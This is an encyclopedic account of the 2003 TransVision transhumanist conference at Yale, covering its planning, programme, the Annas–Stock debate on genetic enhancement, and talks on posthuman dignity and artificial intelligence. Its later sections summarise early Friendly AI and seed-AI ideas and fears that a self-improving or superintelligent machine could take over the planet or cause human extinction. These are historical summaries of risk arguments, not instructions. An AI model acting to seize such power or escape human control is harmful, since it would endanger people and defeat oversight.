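# TransVision 2003 at Yale: the transhumanist conference series comes to North America

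## Background and planning: what the organisers' announcements show

TransVision 2003, a conference on the ethics of human enhancement, took place at Yale University in New Haven, Connecticut, from 27 to 29 June 2003. The World Transhumanist Association (WTA) organised it under the title "The Adaptable Human Body: Transhumanism and Bioethics in the 21st Century". Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, for example by slowing ageing, altering their children's genes or connecting computers to their brains. Many transhumanists hope that this will eventually lead to posthumans, beings whose capacities so far exceed those of present humans that they are no longer clearly human. TransVision was the movement's conference series, and its four previous meetings had all been in Europe.

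Much of the planning is recorded in surviving e-mails. James Hughes, the sociologist who chaired the conference, sent newsletters, price lists and a long list of talks to an internet mailing list that transhumanists had used since the 1990s. These messages are advertisements, so their enthusiasm is unreliable (one newsletter item is headed "Conference Exploding!"). But each message is dated, and a reader can infer a good deal about the organisers' aims from the changes between them.

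### The movement and its earlier meetings

Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits Max More with the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. "Extropy" is a metaphorical opposite of entropy, and people around the institute and its mailing list called themselves extropians. Their principles at first included "spontaneous order", a libertarian idea that More later replaced with "open society". Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, wrote that the movement had grown out of "white, male, affluent, American Internet culture" and had mostly kept a militant version of that culture's libertarianism.

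Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, and David Pearce, a British utilitarian thinker, founded the WTA early in 1998 to bring together transhumanists of all political views. By Bostrom's later account, they also wanted a more mature and academically respectable transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that critics had seen in some earlier gatherings. Bostrom is not a neutral source, but the wish for respectability explains a lot about the Yale conference. The WTA was barely an institution before 2002, when it incorporated as a nonprofit and held its first full board election. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, forwarded the results in *News of the World Transhumanist Association* (Yudkowsky 2002). Fifteen candidates from six countries had stood for ten seats, and Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hughes were among the winners.

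The TransVision series began in 1998, the year the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) was founded. The organisers of TransVision 2006 (2006) listed the European meetings as Weesp in the Netherlands (5 to 7 June 1998), Stockholm (4 to 6 June 1999), London (15 and 16 July 2000) and Berlin (22 to 24 June 2001), and listed none for 2002. Two local groups, Transcedo in the Netherlands and Aleph in Sweden, ran the first two meetings, which den Otter (1999), in *TransVision 2000 mailing list*, called "fairly small, 'inside' gatherings". The London meeting was to be larger and more open to the public. The WTA was to host it jointly with the British branch of Alcor, a company that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them.

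Bostrom (2000) circulated the provisional London programme in *TVMM*. It listed eleven talks, held one after another over two days. Anders Sandberg was to speak on the neuroscience of uploading (copying a human mind into a computer), Bostrom on the ethics of machine intelligence, Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, on his life as a cyborg, and a pop star on class struggle in the information age. The plans also included an optional round of laser-gaming and smart drugs with the Sunday morning coffee. Five of the eleven speakers were listed with a university, so academic speakers were not new to the series when it reached Yale. The London programme had no session for opponents of transhumanism.

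TransVision 2003 was not the first transhumanist conference in North America, as the Extropy Institute had already run a series in California. In May 2002 the WTA's leaders were still considering an annual meeting "possibly co-sponsored with Extropy Institute", according to the newsletter that Yudkowsky forwarded. That co-sponsorship seems not to have happened. By the spring of 2003 Hughes was naming a Yale working group as co-sponsor, and the Extropy Institute's only remaining part was a talk by its president, the artist Natasha Vita-More.

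### Why Yale

Hughes taught health policy at Trinity College in Hartford, in the same state as Yale. He was also the WTA's secretary, hosted a weekly radio programme and advocated a left-leaning "democratic transhumanism" that not everyone in the movement shared. He had already worked with Bostrom in March 2001, when they were looking for speakers for a panel on transhumanism at an academic meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hughes's *Solicitation for Conf Papers on "Transhumanism"* (2001) listed Hughes's address at Trinity College and Bostrom's at Yale's philosophy department.

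Hughes did not explain the choice of Yale in any of his announcements, but Bostrom's post there is the obvious reason. In May 2002 the WTA's conference committee still had no chair. By September, when Hughes (2002) sent out *WTA NEWS September 22, 2002*, the conference had its dates, title, site and first big name. Hughes also reported in that issue that Bostrom, the WTA's chair, was teaching a Yale course on the ethics and policy of new technologies with Bonnie Kaplan and co-chairing a Yale working group on nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and transhumanism. The plan therefore seems to have taken shape over the summer, while Bostrom was at Yale. He left before the conference, and the programme list of April 2003 describes him as a research fellow at Oxford.

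The working group belonged to Yale's Interdisciplinary Bioethics Program and, despite its name, was not a transhumanist club. Its workshops in autumn 2002 included talks by the economist Robin Hanson on computer-simulated people and Andy Miah, a British transhumanist, on enhancement and staying human. There were also talks by the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier on technology and the human soul and Joseph Engelberger, the head of a robotics company, on robots in the service of humanity, as well as one on telemedicine. Hughes did not say what the group's co-sponsorship involved. The WTA's chair had been running the group only months earlier, so the co-sponsorship is weak evidence that Yale's bioethicists in general had become more sympathetic to the movement.

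In March and April 2003, Hughes called the co-sponsor the Working Group on Artificial Intelligence, Nanotechnology and Transhumanism, but in a press release four days before the opening, *Bioethicists Debate the Coming of Post-humanity* (2003), he called it the Working Research Group on Technology and Ethics. He gave no reason for the change. The blander name may have suited journalists better, but it was more than a press officer's choice, since twelve years later The Hastings Center (2015), a bioethics institute, introduced Wendell Wallach as the long-serving chair of Yale's working research group on technology and ethics. Wallach was also on the 2003 programme, as a computer consultant giving a talk on robot morals.

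### Schedule, fees and the Haldane Award

On 28 April, Hughes (2003) gave the timetable in *Transvision conf*. An intensive seminar on transhumanism would fill Thursday 26 June. On Friday at 8 pm, Gregory Stock of the University of California, Los Angeles, and George Annas of Boston University would debate whether humans should accept or reject "the genetic path to the post-human". Saturday would begin with a keynote by the philosopher Greg Pence, "Why Not Re-Invent Humans? Is This The Best We Can Do?", followed by papers, panels, performances and videos until 5 pm. These would continue on Sunday morning, and Ron Bailey, science writer at the libertarian magazine *Reason*, would close the conference with a talk on the politics of genetically engineering people.

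Both keynote speakers were sympathetic to transhumanism. A year earlier Hughes had offered one of Pence's books for review, remarking that "Greg is a transhumanist but doesn't know it yet". Annas, the only sceptic in a plenary slot, shared the platform with an opponent.

Registration prices rose steeply after 1 April. Hughes (2003), in *Last chance to register for Transvision 2003*, offered places until then at $95, or $75 for full members of the WTA, $65 for students and retired people, and $55 for students and retired people who were also members. The four rates then rose to $135, $125, $115 and $105. WTA membership cost $25 a year for an employed person in a rich country and $10 for a student. For early registrants, the member discount covered $20 of the $25 fee, or the whole $10 for students, which encouraged them to join. Buffet tickets were extra, at $30 for Friday and $35 for Saturday.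 A non-member who registered at the full rate in May and attended both buffets paid $200, excluding accommodation.

Saturday's buffet was also the first J.B.S. Haldane Award banquet. The WTA named this student prize after the British biologist whose 1923 essay *Daedalus* predicted test-tube babies and defended biological invention against disgust. Yudkowsky (2002) relayed the terms in *Call for Papers*. The prize was $250 for the undergraduate paper that contributed most to transhumanist thought, with a chance of publication in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics* or the WTA's own journal. Entrants had to be WTA members and submit by 1 February 2003, and the organisers promised to contact the winner by 1 May. Hughes did not name a winner in either the April announcement or the June press release, and the first winner remains unidentified. The next year's winner was Kip Werking,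 for a paper called "The Posthuman Condition", according to Fight Aging!'s *Reporting on TransVision 2004*.

William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist at the National Science Foundation, gave the address at the dinner where a student prize was awarded, almost certainly on Saturday 28 June 2003. The call for papers and the announcements of March and April all give that evening. The heading of Bainbridge's *Challenge and Response* dates the dinner to 25 June, but that was a Wednesday, the day before the preliminary seminar, and the organisers are unlikely to have moved the dinner to a night when most of the guests had yet to arrive. The heading is also later than the announcements, since it comes from the website of an institute that did not exist until 2004. In the speech, Bainbridge warned that science was stagnating and predicted that its friends would one day have to build "a network of clandestine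 groups" to survive a hostile society.

### The programme by subject

The fullest account of the plan is *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale*, a list of talks, most with abstracts, that Hughes (2003) posted on 11 April. It has 51 entries, one for each speaker or pair of speakers. The table counts titles instead, because they better show what the conference was about. The Friday debate and a panel on fairness in sport each appear twice, under two speakers, and the ethicist Dorothy Wertz has two papers in a single entry, so there are 51 − 2 + 1 = 50 titles. Each is counted once, under the main subject of its title and abstract.

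| Subject | Titles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Personhood, ethics and philosophy | 17 | 34% |
| Disability and the body (including sport, prostheses and implants) | 9 | 18% |
| Genetics and reproduction | 7 | 14% |
| Life extension | 5 | 10% |
| Artificial intelligence | 5 | 10% |
| Forecasting and world development | 4 | 8% |
| Movement-building | 2 | 4% |
| Nanotechnology | 1 | 2% |

The five AI titles are Wallach's on robot morals, David Calverley's on AI as a legal entity, Michael Anissimov's on smarter-than-human intelligence, and two on consciousness, by Stuart Hameroff and Anatoly Nichvoloda. Other people would classify the talks differently. Yudkowsky worked on AI, but his abstract for "Posthumanity: A Nice Place To Live?" does not mention it, so the talk is counted here under philosophy. John Smart's talk on accelerating change is counted under forecasting. Adding those two to the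 five would raise AI's share to 7 in 50, or 14 per cent, while leaving out the two talks on consciousness would reduce the original five to 3 in 50, or 6 per cent. AI was a side subject on any of these counts. AI and nanotechnology together account for six titles, although they had supplied two of the three nouns in the co-sponsor's name.

The count also understates how prominent genetics was, because it weights the closing keynote the same as a paper by a second-year undergraduate. Two of the three plenary events, the debate and Bailey's talk, were about genetic engineering. Pence's entry is counted under philosophy because it has a title but no abstract, but he was best known for a book defending human cloning.

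The announcements record only what the organisers planned. Hughes (2002) announced thirteen speakers in *WTA News December 16, 2002*, but three were no longer listed by April: the engineer Steve Mann, the nanotechnology author Douglas Mulhall and the bioethicist Gregor Wolbring. The list may have changed again between April and June. A listed title is reliable only where someone reported hearing the talk. Reason's *Making the Future Safe* does so for the Australian philosopher William Grey, quoting his paper on "design constraints" for posthumans. The April list names 53 people, and the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of human genetic engineering, later put attendance at about 130. If everyone on the list came, about two in five attendees were speakers.

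### Whom the organisers wanted to reach

In his March announcement, Hughes promised to start a discussion with communities that transhumanists had seldom talked to: professional bioethicists, anti-technology activists, and critical social theorists of science and technology. By 28 April he had added advocates of disability and transgender rights and revised the opening questions to match. He replaced a question about whether people would "migrate to silicon" with one about whether new technologies would integrate disabled people or push them further to the margins of "a eugenic society". The programme list, which dates from between the two announcements, already includes the disability papers, so he was probably updating the advertisement to match the speakers he had.

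He did get bioethicists. Besides Annas, Pence and Wertz, the list includes Linda MacDonald Glenn of the American Medical Association's Institute for Ethics, Françoise Baylis of Dalhousie University, and Evelyne Shuster, the founder of a hospital ethics committee in Philadelphia. Disability is nearly as well covered, though more by scholars than by campaigners. Anita Silvers and David Wasserman, who had both published on disability and justice, shared the panel on sport. Barbara Gibson, a physical therapist, was studying young men who live with ventilators, and Andrew Ward and Paul Baker of Georgia Tech had a paper on access to the workplace. The loss of Wolbring, who directed a centre on bioethics, culture and disability, weakened this coverage.

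No title or abstract concerns transgender people, and no speaker's biography mentions a transgender organisation. The closest to a transgender advocate is the historian Alice Dreger, who chaired the board of the Intersex Society of North America. That society worked for people born with atypical sex anatomies and opposed unwanted surgery on them, which is a different cause from access to surgery that people want. Critical theory has a small presence. Gibson drew on the French philosophers Deleuze and Guattari, and the artist Lanfranco Aceti disputed Baudrillard's and Virilio's views of the cyborg body.

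No anti-technology activists appear on the list. Two entries openly oppose the transhumanist programme, but neither is by an opponent of technology. Annas wanted a treaty against inheritable genetic enhancement that would still allow medical uses. Mark Gubrud, whose "Humanist Response to Transhumanism" called it irrational and immoral to subordinate humanity to any "higher purpose", was a physicist who had recently completed a doctorate on devices for quantum computers. Wesley J. Smith is not listed. The previous September he had attacked Stock, Pence, Hughes and Bostrom by name in *National Review* as a threat to human dignity, and all four were due to speak. Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, the best-known American opponents of enhancement, are also absent. About a quarter of the people on the list came from the WTA's board, its local chapters or the Extropy Institute.

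## The dispute over who should decide about enhancement: what witnesses and the press reported

Most of the evidence for what people said at Yale comes from three published accounts. Ronald Bailey wrote the fullest one, for Reason. He was the conference's closing speaker, and in the abstract of his talk he promised to show that fears of posthumanity were "exaggerated and/or misconceived". He interrupts his summary of the opening debate to rebut one speaker and ends by siding with the other. He quotes enough for readers to tell most of the debaters' arguments from his own, although he chose what to quote.

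Erik Baard covered the meeting for the New York weekly *The Village Voice* in *Cyborg Liberation Front* (2003). Much of his article comes from interviews with people who were not on the programme, such as the Australian judge Michael Kirby and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, so it is a better guide to the wider argument than to the conference. The bioethicist Carl Elliott wrote the most critical account, *Humanity 2.0*, for *The Wilson Quarterly*. He acknowledges that he attended only the Thursday seminar, in the basement of a college dormitory. He learned about the weekend from correspondence and, presumably, from the presentations that the WTA had put online.

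The accounts disagree about attendance. Bailey mentions "130 or so" people and Baard 160. The Center for Genetics and Society also gives about 130, but may have taken the figure from Bailey. None of them explained how they had counted, and the seminar, the Friday debate and the weekend sessions may have drawn different numbers. The 53 people on the April programme would have made up about two fifths of a crowd of 130, or a third of 160.

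### The debate between George Annas and Gregory Stock

The two debaters had given their positions in Hughes's press release. Annas, a professor of health law, wanted a global treaty that would ban the most dangerous genetic technologies but allow "beneficial medical applications". Without one, he warned, the world risked "genetic genocide". Stock wanted parents to have broad rights to clone and to make inheritable improvements to their children's genes. He accepted minimal regulation that protected the child's safety, but he trusted individual parents more than "political or judicial panels".

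The press release describes the treaty as a ban on cloning and inheritable "enhancements", but Annas's proposal was broader. He, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi published it in a 2002 law article whose subtitle calls for a treaty prohibiting cloning and "inheritable alterations". That wording would also cover removing a disease gene from an embryo, so the medical uses Annas meant to allow were presumably those that affect only the patient.

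According to Bailey, Stock spoke first. He argued that new techniques start in small populations, then spread if they work and fade if they do not. He said countries should therefore try different policies and learn from the results, which a global ban would make impossible. He thought critics' real fear was that the technologies would "work and work gloriously".

Annas compared the excitement over genetic engineering to the space-age belief that people would soon travel to Mars and the stars. He called reproductive cloning a "non-issue", although he wanted to make it an international crime, and explained that he had hoped cloning would give the world "something to agree on". Stock also thought cloning unimportant, because so few people would want it. The two men disagreed mainly about inheritable changes.

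Annas wanted innovators to need a regulator's permission for "species-altering or species-endangering experiments". The regulator would apply the precautionary principle, under which whoever proposes a risky activity must first show that it is safe. Stock replied that the principle was a way to "blockade research" without admitting it, and that he cared about individual people, not the species. Annas then conceded that genetic engineering of humans might be acceptable once it had proved safe "in 20 generations of primates". For rhesus monkeys, which first give birth at about four years old, that test would take about eighty years.

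Annas also objected that children cannot consent to changes in their genes. Stock answered that requiring consent would also forbid giving them drugs or vaccines. Annas then warned that enhanced people, wealthy and very strong, might see everyone else as candidates for slavery. Stock expected society to divide by philosophy more than by wealth, with people in developing countries adopting enhancement first because they were eager to catch up. Annas found this ludicrous because poor countries could not afford medicines for malaria or HIV. Stock pointed to the rich people in poor countries, and to polls in which majorities in Thailand and India said they would use genetic engineering to improve their children's prospects, though the polls did not measure whether they could afford it.

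During audience questions, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked Annas why he trusted government to be "good enough to not get us all killed". Annas said that a world government was needed but admitted that there was "certainly no certainty to this". Bailey called this a "nonresponse". In closing, Stock said that if precaution delayed a cure for cancer from 2020 to 2030, tens of millions of people who could have lived would die. Annas closed by saying that humanity had a poor record of preventing environmental damage, poverty and genocide, and should take precautions against the next harm.

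Annas's point about consent, as Bailey reports it, fails for the reason Stock gave. William Grey, who was on the weekend's programme, examined a better version, the principle that nobody should place individuals at significant risk without their consent. A vaccine exposes a child to a small risk to avoid a larger one, whereas an untested enhancement exposes a child who would have been healthy to an unknown risk for an added benefit. But this version weakens as the technique becomes safer, and it gives no reason to forbid correcting a serious inherited disease.

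Annas's argument was stronger for mistakes that are hard to undo. Trial and error works well when errors show up quickly and mostly hurt the people who took the chance. The harm from an inherited change might appear only decades later, in people who did not choose the change and may already have passed it on. Stock answered that parents who treasure their children would not use treatments they thought unproven. Hughes, who opposed bans, later gave a reason to doubt this. In a November 2004 interview that circulated with Alyssa Ford's *The Next Digital Divide* (2005), he cited oestrogen replacement as a treatment that the public had adopted to hold off ageing and then found to be deadly.

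Stock's best argument was his count of lives lost to delay, and the arithmetic is sound, since cancer kills millions every year. But a cancer drug does not alter the patient's descendants, so Annas's treaty would not restrict it. The count is an argument against a precautionary regulator with power over all of medicine, and even then Stock would have to subtract the lives that regulator saved by stopping bad treatments. Elliott mentions Jesse Gelsinger's death in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, which is the kind of death such a regulator might prevent.

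Yudkowsky's question was harder for Annas to answer than Stock's arithmetic. If governments have failed to prevent genocide and poverty, it is not obvious why a new world authority would do better with genetic enhancement. Annas could reply that, given those failures, it is unwise to count on repairing any damage afterwards, but that would justify caution without settling who should decide.

Few people in the hall seem to have been open to persuasion. Baard found the exchange "oddly perfunctory" and thought the audience felt "the inevitability of revolution in their bones". Hughes told him that opposing enhancement was like opposing the plough, which was coming even though some people would oppose it.

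### Bostrom on posthuman dignity

Nick Bostrom gave a longer answer to the fear of a superior caste. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Our Human and Posthuman Dignity* (2015) lists his Yale talk of that title as an invited keynote, although Hughes's April timetable named only Pence and Bailey as keynote speakers. Bostrom developed the talk into a paper, *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), in which he thanks the Yale audience and two others that had heard earlier versions. The April abstract already contains the paper's main claim, that technology has changed people profoundly without making them less human and that the idea of dignity should extend to posthumans. The abstract does not mention Annas, so Bostrom may have added the paper's direct reply to him later.

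Bostrom addresses two fears in the paper, one of which is that becoming posthuman would degrade people. Leon Kass, who chaired President Bush's bioethics council, had predicted that technical mastery of human nature would lead to something like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, with its drugged and contented citizens. Bostrom answers that Huxley's citizens are not posthuman, because their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them instead of enhancing them.

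The other fear is violence. Annas and his co-authors wrote that posthumans would probably see ordinary humans as "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary humans might attack first. Bostrom replies that societies already contain people of very unequal strength and intelligence, and that laws restrain the strong. He notes that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could in principle gang up and kill the shortest tenth, but do not. He also doubts that there would be two separate species, since people with different enhancements would probably form a continuum with each other and with the unenhanced.

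The height example is only partly reassuring, because Annas was worried about a large gap in power, and tall people are not much more powerful than short ones. Bostrom does acknowledge that someone might try to create a being so capable that it, or a few like it, could take over the planet. He thinks superintelligent machines might make this a concern in a few decades, and writes that the programmer of such a machine should have to make a strong case that launching it would be safer than the alternative. That is close to the burden of proof Annas wanted for genetic engineering. Here the two men disagree mainly about whether altering children's genes is dangerous enough to require it.

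Bostrom then separates two meanings of dignity. The first is moral status, especially the right to a basic level of respect. The second is worthiness or excellence, which people have in different degrees. Francis Fukuyama had argued that equal dignity depends on something unique to humans, and that giving up this idea would endanger liberal democracy. Bostrom replies that one group can gain moral status without another losing it, as happened when Western societies extended it to men without property, women and non-white people. Those societies could extend it again to posthumans, who might also have more dignity in the second sense than anyone alive today.

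His history only partly answers Fukuyama. The groups that won equal status had been wrongly thought inferior and were no less able than those who already had it. Posthumans would by definition be far more capable than ordinary people. Equality would then depend on posthumans continuing to respect people they had good reason to think less able and perhaps, on Bostrom's own account, less admirable. He shows that such respect is possible, but not that it is likely.

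Bostrom was closer to Stock than to Annas on who should decide. He argued that adults should choose for themselves and that parents should normally choose for their children-to-be, because the alternative is blind chance. Had Mother Nature been a real parent, he remarked, "she would have been in jail for child abuse and murder". He thought the state could step in against harmful genetic interventions, as it already does against neglect and abuse.

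### Hughes's democratic transhumanism

The conference's title and announcements were about bioethics and the body, not democracy, and Hughes listed his own talk as "Transhumanist Bioethics: An Overview". Democratic control of enhancement was his personal cause, and it came up at the conference through him and through the arguments over regulation. He was already writing a book about it, *Citizen Cyborg*, which he published the next year.

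Hughes (2002) gives the most systematic version in *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*. The essay is dated December 2002 but describes the Yale conference, so he must have revised it later. He starts from the claim that people are generally happier when they control the natural and social forces that govern their lives. Science gives them control over nature and democracy over society, so he thinks anyone who values one should value the other. In practice, he wanted makers of enhancements to have to prove them safe before use, and national health insurance to pay for them. The jacket of his *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) adds patent reform and a guaranteed basic income.

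In much of the essay, Hughes tries to persuade libertarian transhumanists that they need the state. He writes that no company can insure itself against accidentally destroying the biosphere, so governments have to guard against catastrophes. A frightened public will demand bans unless it can trust the regulators, and it will resent enhancements that only the rich can buy. Enhanced people will also need legal protection, because at first they will be a small minority, however well armed. Hughes also argues that transhumanists are badly placed to revere markets for being natural, since they want to replace the products of blind evolution with deliberate design. He is responding to the idea, which many libertarians took from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that markets work well because nobody designed them.

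These arguments show that some government is needed, which fewer libertarians would deny than Hughes implies. They give less support to public funding of enhancement, since a state could regulate safety and punish violence without paying for anyone to be enhanced. Hughes bases his case for funding partly on a prediction that voters will not tolerate enhancement unless they can share in it.

His quarrel with the extropians went back further. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes had quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, a board member of the Extropy Institute, as saying that the social effects of advanced robots were "largely irrelevant" because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Hughes thought a movement that talked like this would never win over the public. Despite this disagreement over ideas, the Extropy Institute had affiliated with the WTA by 2002. Some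 libertarians nevertheless came to regard the WTA as socialist. In *Politics of the WTA*, Hughes (2006) called the charge "simply incomprehensible" but confirmed that he had belonged to the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980.

Hughes also wanted to change who counts as a citizen. "Rights are for persons, not humans," he said in the 2004 interview. In this theory, a person is any self-aware being. Great apes and posthumans may qualify, while foetuses and the brain-dead are human but not persons. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Book Review Citizen Cyborg by James Hughes* (2005) objected that once some humans count as less than persons, universal human rights are lost, and moral worth depends on who has the power to draw the line. The objection has force because a test of self-awareness might also exclude newborn babies and people with severe dementia. Bostrom's paper avoids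 most of this problem by arguing only for adding posthumans to those who already have full moral status and leaving the borderline human cases for separate discussion.

Hughes wanted voters and their governments to decide how to test and distribute enhancements, but he did not want a majority to be able to forbid them. In the 2004 interview he compared control of one's own body and mind to gay marriage, which he thought the courts should protect even where voters had rejected it in referendums. He was harsher when he spoke to Baard. He said that if "bio-Luddites", his name for opponents of enhancement, banned the technology by law or used terror to keep people from it, there might "come a time for the legitimate use of violence in self-defense", although a black market would arise long before that. Hughes therefore agreed with Stock that individuals should decide whether to use enhancements,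 and differed from him mainly in how much he wanted the state to do afterwards.

He also hoped to find allies among people who already claimed a right to change their bodies. The April programme had no speaker from a transgender organisation, but Hughes describes a workshop on the future of sex and gender where Vanessa Foster, chair of the National Transgender Action Coalition, announced that she was a pre-operative transsexual and that transsexuals were the first transhumanists. She illustrated her talk with stills from Frankenstein films. Hughes recalled "stunned but open expressions" among the largely straight male audience, and took them as a sign of how much work transhumanists still had to do.

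### Elliott's criticisms

Elliott had briefly hoped to find old-fashioned utopians at Yale who wanted to use technology to build a better society. Instead, he heard "angry, libertarian rhetoric" at the seminar, mostly from people who seemed to want to be "left alone with their computers". He was also struck by how calmly they reacted when Robin Hanson described a plan for betting on terrorist attacks. Grey, who stayed for the conference itself, told Elliott he had never met so many highly intelligent people with such "barking mad" views.

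Going by the WTA's own polls, the seminar seems not to have been typical of the membership. In 2003, 23 per cent of members polled chose one of the labels that Hughes grouped as libertarian, and 35 per cent chose one that he grouped as socialist or progressive. Two years later the shares were 22 and 38 per cent. But not everyone at the seminar was a member, and many were journalists or curious outsiders. The extropians' mailing list, where Hughes had advertised the conference, was much more libertarian. In a poll there in early 2002, 56 per cent of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists. Elliott may therefore have been right about the people at the seminar but wrong about the association.

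He also argues for collective decisions on grounds that don't depend on who attended. He writes that many enhancements are remedies for stigma, and that each person who uses one makes the stigma worse for everyone else. He takes his examples from the philosopher Margaret Olivia Little. The more breast enlargements surgeons perform, the more firmly society prefers large breasts, and every operation on a "Jewish nose" strengthens the standard that led the patient to have it. Patients may end up worse off as a group even though no individual is making a mistake. Stock's trial and error would not correct this, because every operation counts as a success for the person who chose it.

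The argument works best for advantages that depend on comparison, such as height or looks. It is weaker for resistance to disease, which is worth having even if everybody has it. It also doesn't show that the collective decision should be a ban. Hughes's public funding is also a collective decision, though paying for everyone's cosmetic surgery would do little to reduce the pressure to have it.

Elliott wrote that the conference "did not include a single presentation on the ethics or regulation of biomedical ...". The list of talks that Hughes posted in April contradicts this, if the speakers gave the talks they had promised. Jason Scott Robert and Françoise Baylis were to assess ethical objections to research that puts human cells into animals. Dorothy Wertz was to go through 21 arguments against human cloning and conclude that only the one about safety was valid. George Dvorsky of the Toronto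 Transhumanist Association, who favoured designer babies, conceded in his abstract that they would need "monitoring and regulation".

Elliott's main worry, however, was the safety of the people researchers test new treatments on. He had in mind Gelsinger's death and the federal government's temporary shutdowns of research at several leading universities. No title or abstract on the April list deals with the review of clinical trials or the protection of volunteers. The closest the conference is known to have come to the subject was Annas's demand for twenty generations of primates.

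## The talks on artificial intelligence and future risks: what abstracts and later papers show

Artificial intelligence had a place at a conference about the human body because the WTA included AIs in its idea of posthumans. The Center for Genetics and Society noted that the WTA's website said a posthuman might be a completely synthetic AI. The series had already covered the subject at its Berlin meeting, where Michna (2001), in *Transition*, discussed how "hyperintelligent" artificial life might take over from humans, which some people thought possible within 20 years.

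Several talks on Hughes's April list concern AI, nanotechnology or the Singularity, a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast to foresee. Only Eliezer Yudkowsky's appears in any of the three published accounts of the conference. The evidence for the others is an abstract of a few sentences and, in some cases, the speaker's later writing. Most of these speakers probably gave their talks and went unreported because the reporters were mainly interested in the Friday debate, but the abstracts show only what they meant to argue.

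The speakers had three worries about machines: that they might become more capable than people, that they would have to make moral decisions, and that some might deserve rights. People who took one of these worries seriously often had little interest in the other two.

### Machines more capable than people

Michael Anissimov, a computer science student born in 1984, was to make the most direct case that machines would overtake people. According to his abstract, accelerating progress in nanotechnology, cognitive science and computing would allow "genuinely smarter than human intelligence" by mid-century. He planned to discuss the possible consequences and suggest how transhumanists could make a good outcome more likely. The abstract does not list his suggestions, but they probably included support for the work of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, since he volunteered there.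 The institute made him its advocacy director in April 2004 (Emerson 2004, in *The SIAI Voice*).

Forecasts like Anissimov's relied heavily on trends in computing power. The philosopher Colin Allen later objected to that reasoning in *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), writing that people who extrapolate from the doubling of computing power every 18 months often assume that intelligence is fundamentally a computational process. The doubling does not prove that assumption. But a machine could outperform people at most tasks even if no one had settled what intelligence fundamentally is, so the objection weakens the argument for the forecasts more than the forecasts themselves.

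The institute's answer to the danger was Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for a self-improving AI designed to stay benevolent. He set out the idea in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). "Friendly" referred to the machine's actions, not its manner. At a panel in June 2001, according to Reason's *Live from Extro 5* (2001), Anders Sandberg defined friendliness as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human harming actions". The panel also discussed software features that might ensure friendliness, and the institute had drawn up guidelines.

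The institute hoped to build the first such machine itself and planned to start with a "seed AI", a program that could improve its own design. A mistake in an ordinary program's goals does limited harm, but a seed AI might carry such a mistake into far more capable versions of itself. The institute therefore had a policy of not starting any project with a major potential for existential risk until it had proved that the result would be good for all humanity. An existential risk is a threat that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. By May 2004, Emerson was describing *Creating Friendly AI* as an "informal precursor" to a formal theory that was still unfinished. The development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky.

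Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could recognise moral improvement, as people do when they see that Gandhi was more altruistic than they are. Such a machine could become wiser than its programmers by standards they would accept, but only if it shared people's basic moral outlook. Otherwise it would regard Gandhi, in Yudkowsky's words, as "just someone with strangely different goals", and greater intelligence would not obviously correct that. He did not want to control the machine with a list of rules. In the summer of 2004 the institute planned a website, "3 Laws Unsafe", to encourage criticism of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, timed for the release of the film *I, Robot*.

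Yudkowsky's Yale talk, "Posthumanity: A Nice Place To Live?", seems to have been more cheerful. In the abstract, he invites listeners to "step outside the human space" and consider some very large changes, and says that change is sometimes for the better. Elliott quotes one sentence from the paper, which says that transhumanists lack the usual "yuck" reaction and see such technologies as "just an ordinary part of the natural universe". Elliott missed the weekend, so he may have taken the sentence from the online version. Yudkowsky very probably gave the talk, since the quotation shows that he wrote the paper and Reason reported that he was in the hall on Friday.

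Yudkowsky's talk may also have covered questions from his earlier essay, *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), which asked whether eternal life would be boring, how much fun the universe could contain and whether people would need artificial danger to enjoy themselves. Neither the abstract nor Elliott's quotation mentions AI or extinction. Yudkowsky's only recorded remark at the conference about catastrophe was his question to Annas.

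Yudkowsky later became known for a much darker view. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Anna Salamon borrowed his image of human minds as a small dot in a vast space of possible minds. In 2003 he had invited people to look around outside the human part of that space, but Salamon used the idea as a warning. She argued that a machine from elsewhere in the space could have almost any goal, and said that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "would kill us". Yudkowsky's institute had once recruited programmers to build superintelligence. Two decades later, in September 2025, he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. They called for an international halt to its development.

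John Smart had a broader subject than either of them. He planned to ask whether accelerating change would ever slow down, and to review explanations for the acceleration from cosmology and computing. He was also organising a conference at Stanford that September. *The World's First Singularity Conference* (Emerson, 2003) advertised it to a mailing list about the Singularity.

### Gubrud's case against replacing humanity

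Anissimov and Yudkowsky wanted the arrival of greater minds to go well, but Mark Gubrud did not think people should want such minds to replace them. He argued in his abstract that nobody can describe a human identity passing to another species, or a self passing to another body, without invoking "supernatural entities".

Uploading illustrates the argument most clearly. If a machine scans a woman's brain without damaging it and runs a copy on a computer, she is still in the chair, and nothing has left her body. Anyone who says that she has moved into the computer seems to be assuming that something like a soul moved. Many transhumanists would answer that a person is a pattern of information, which can exist in two places. But then she is two people, who both remember buying her house and may disagree about what to do next. The pattern theory avoids the supernatural but gives up much of what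 people ordinarily mean by surviving.

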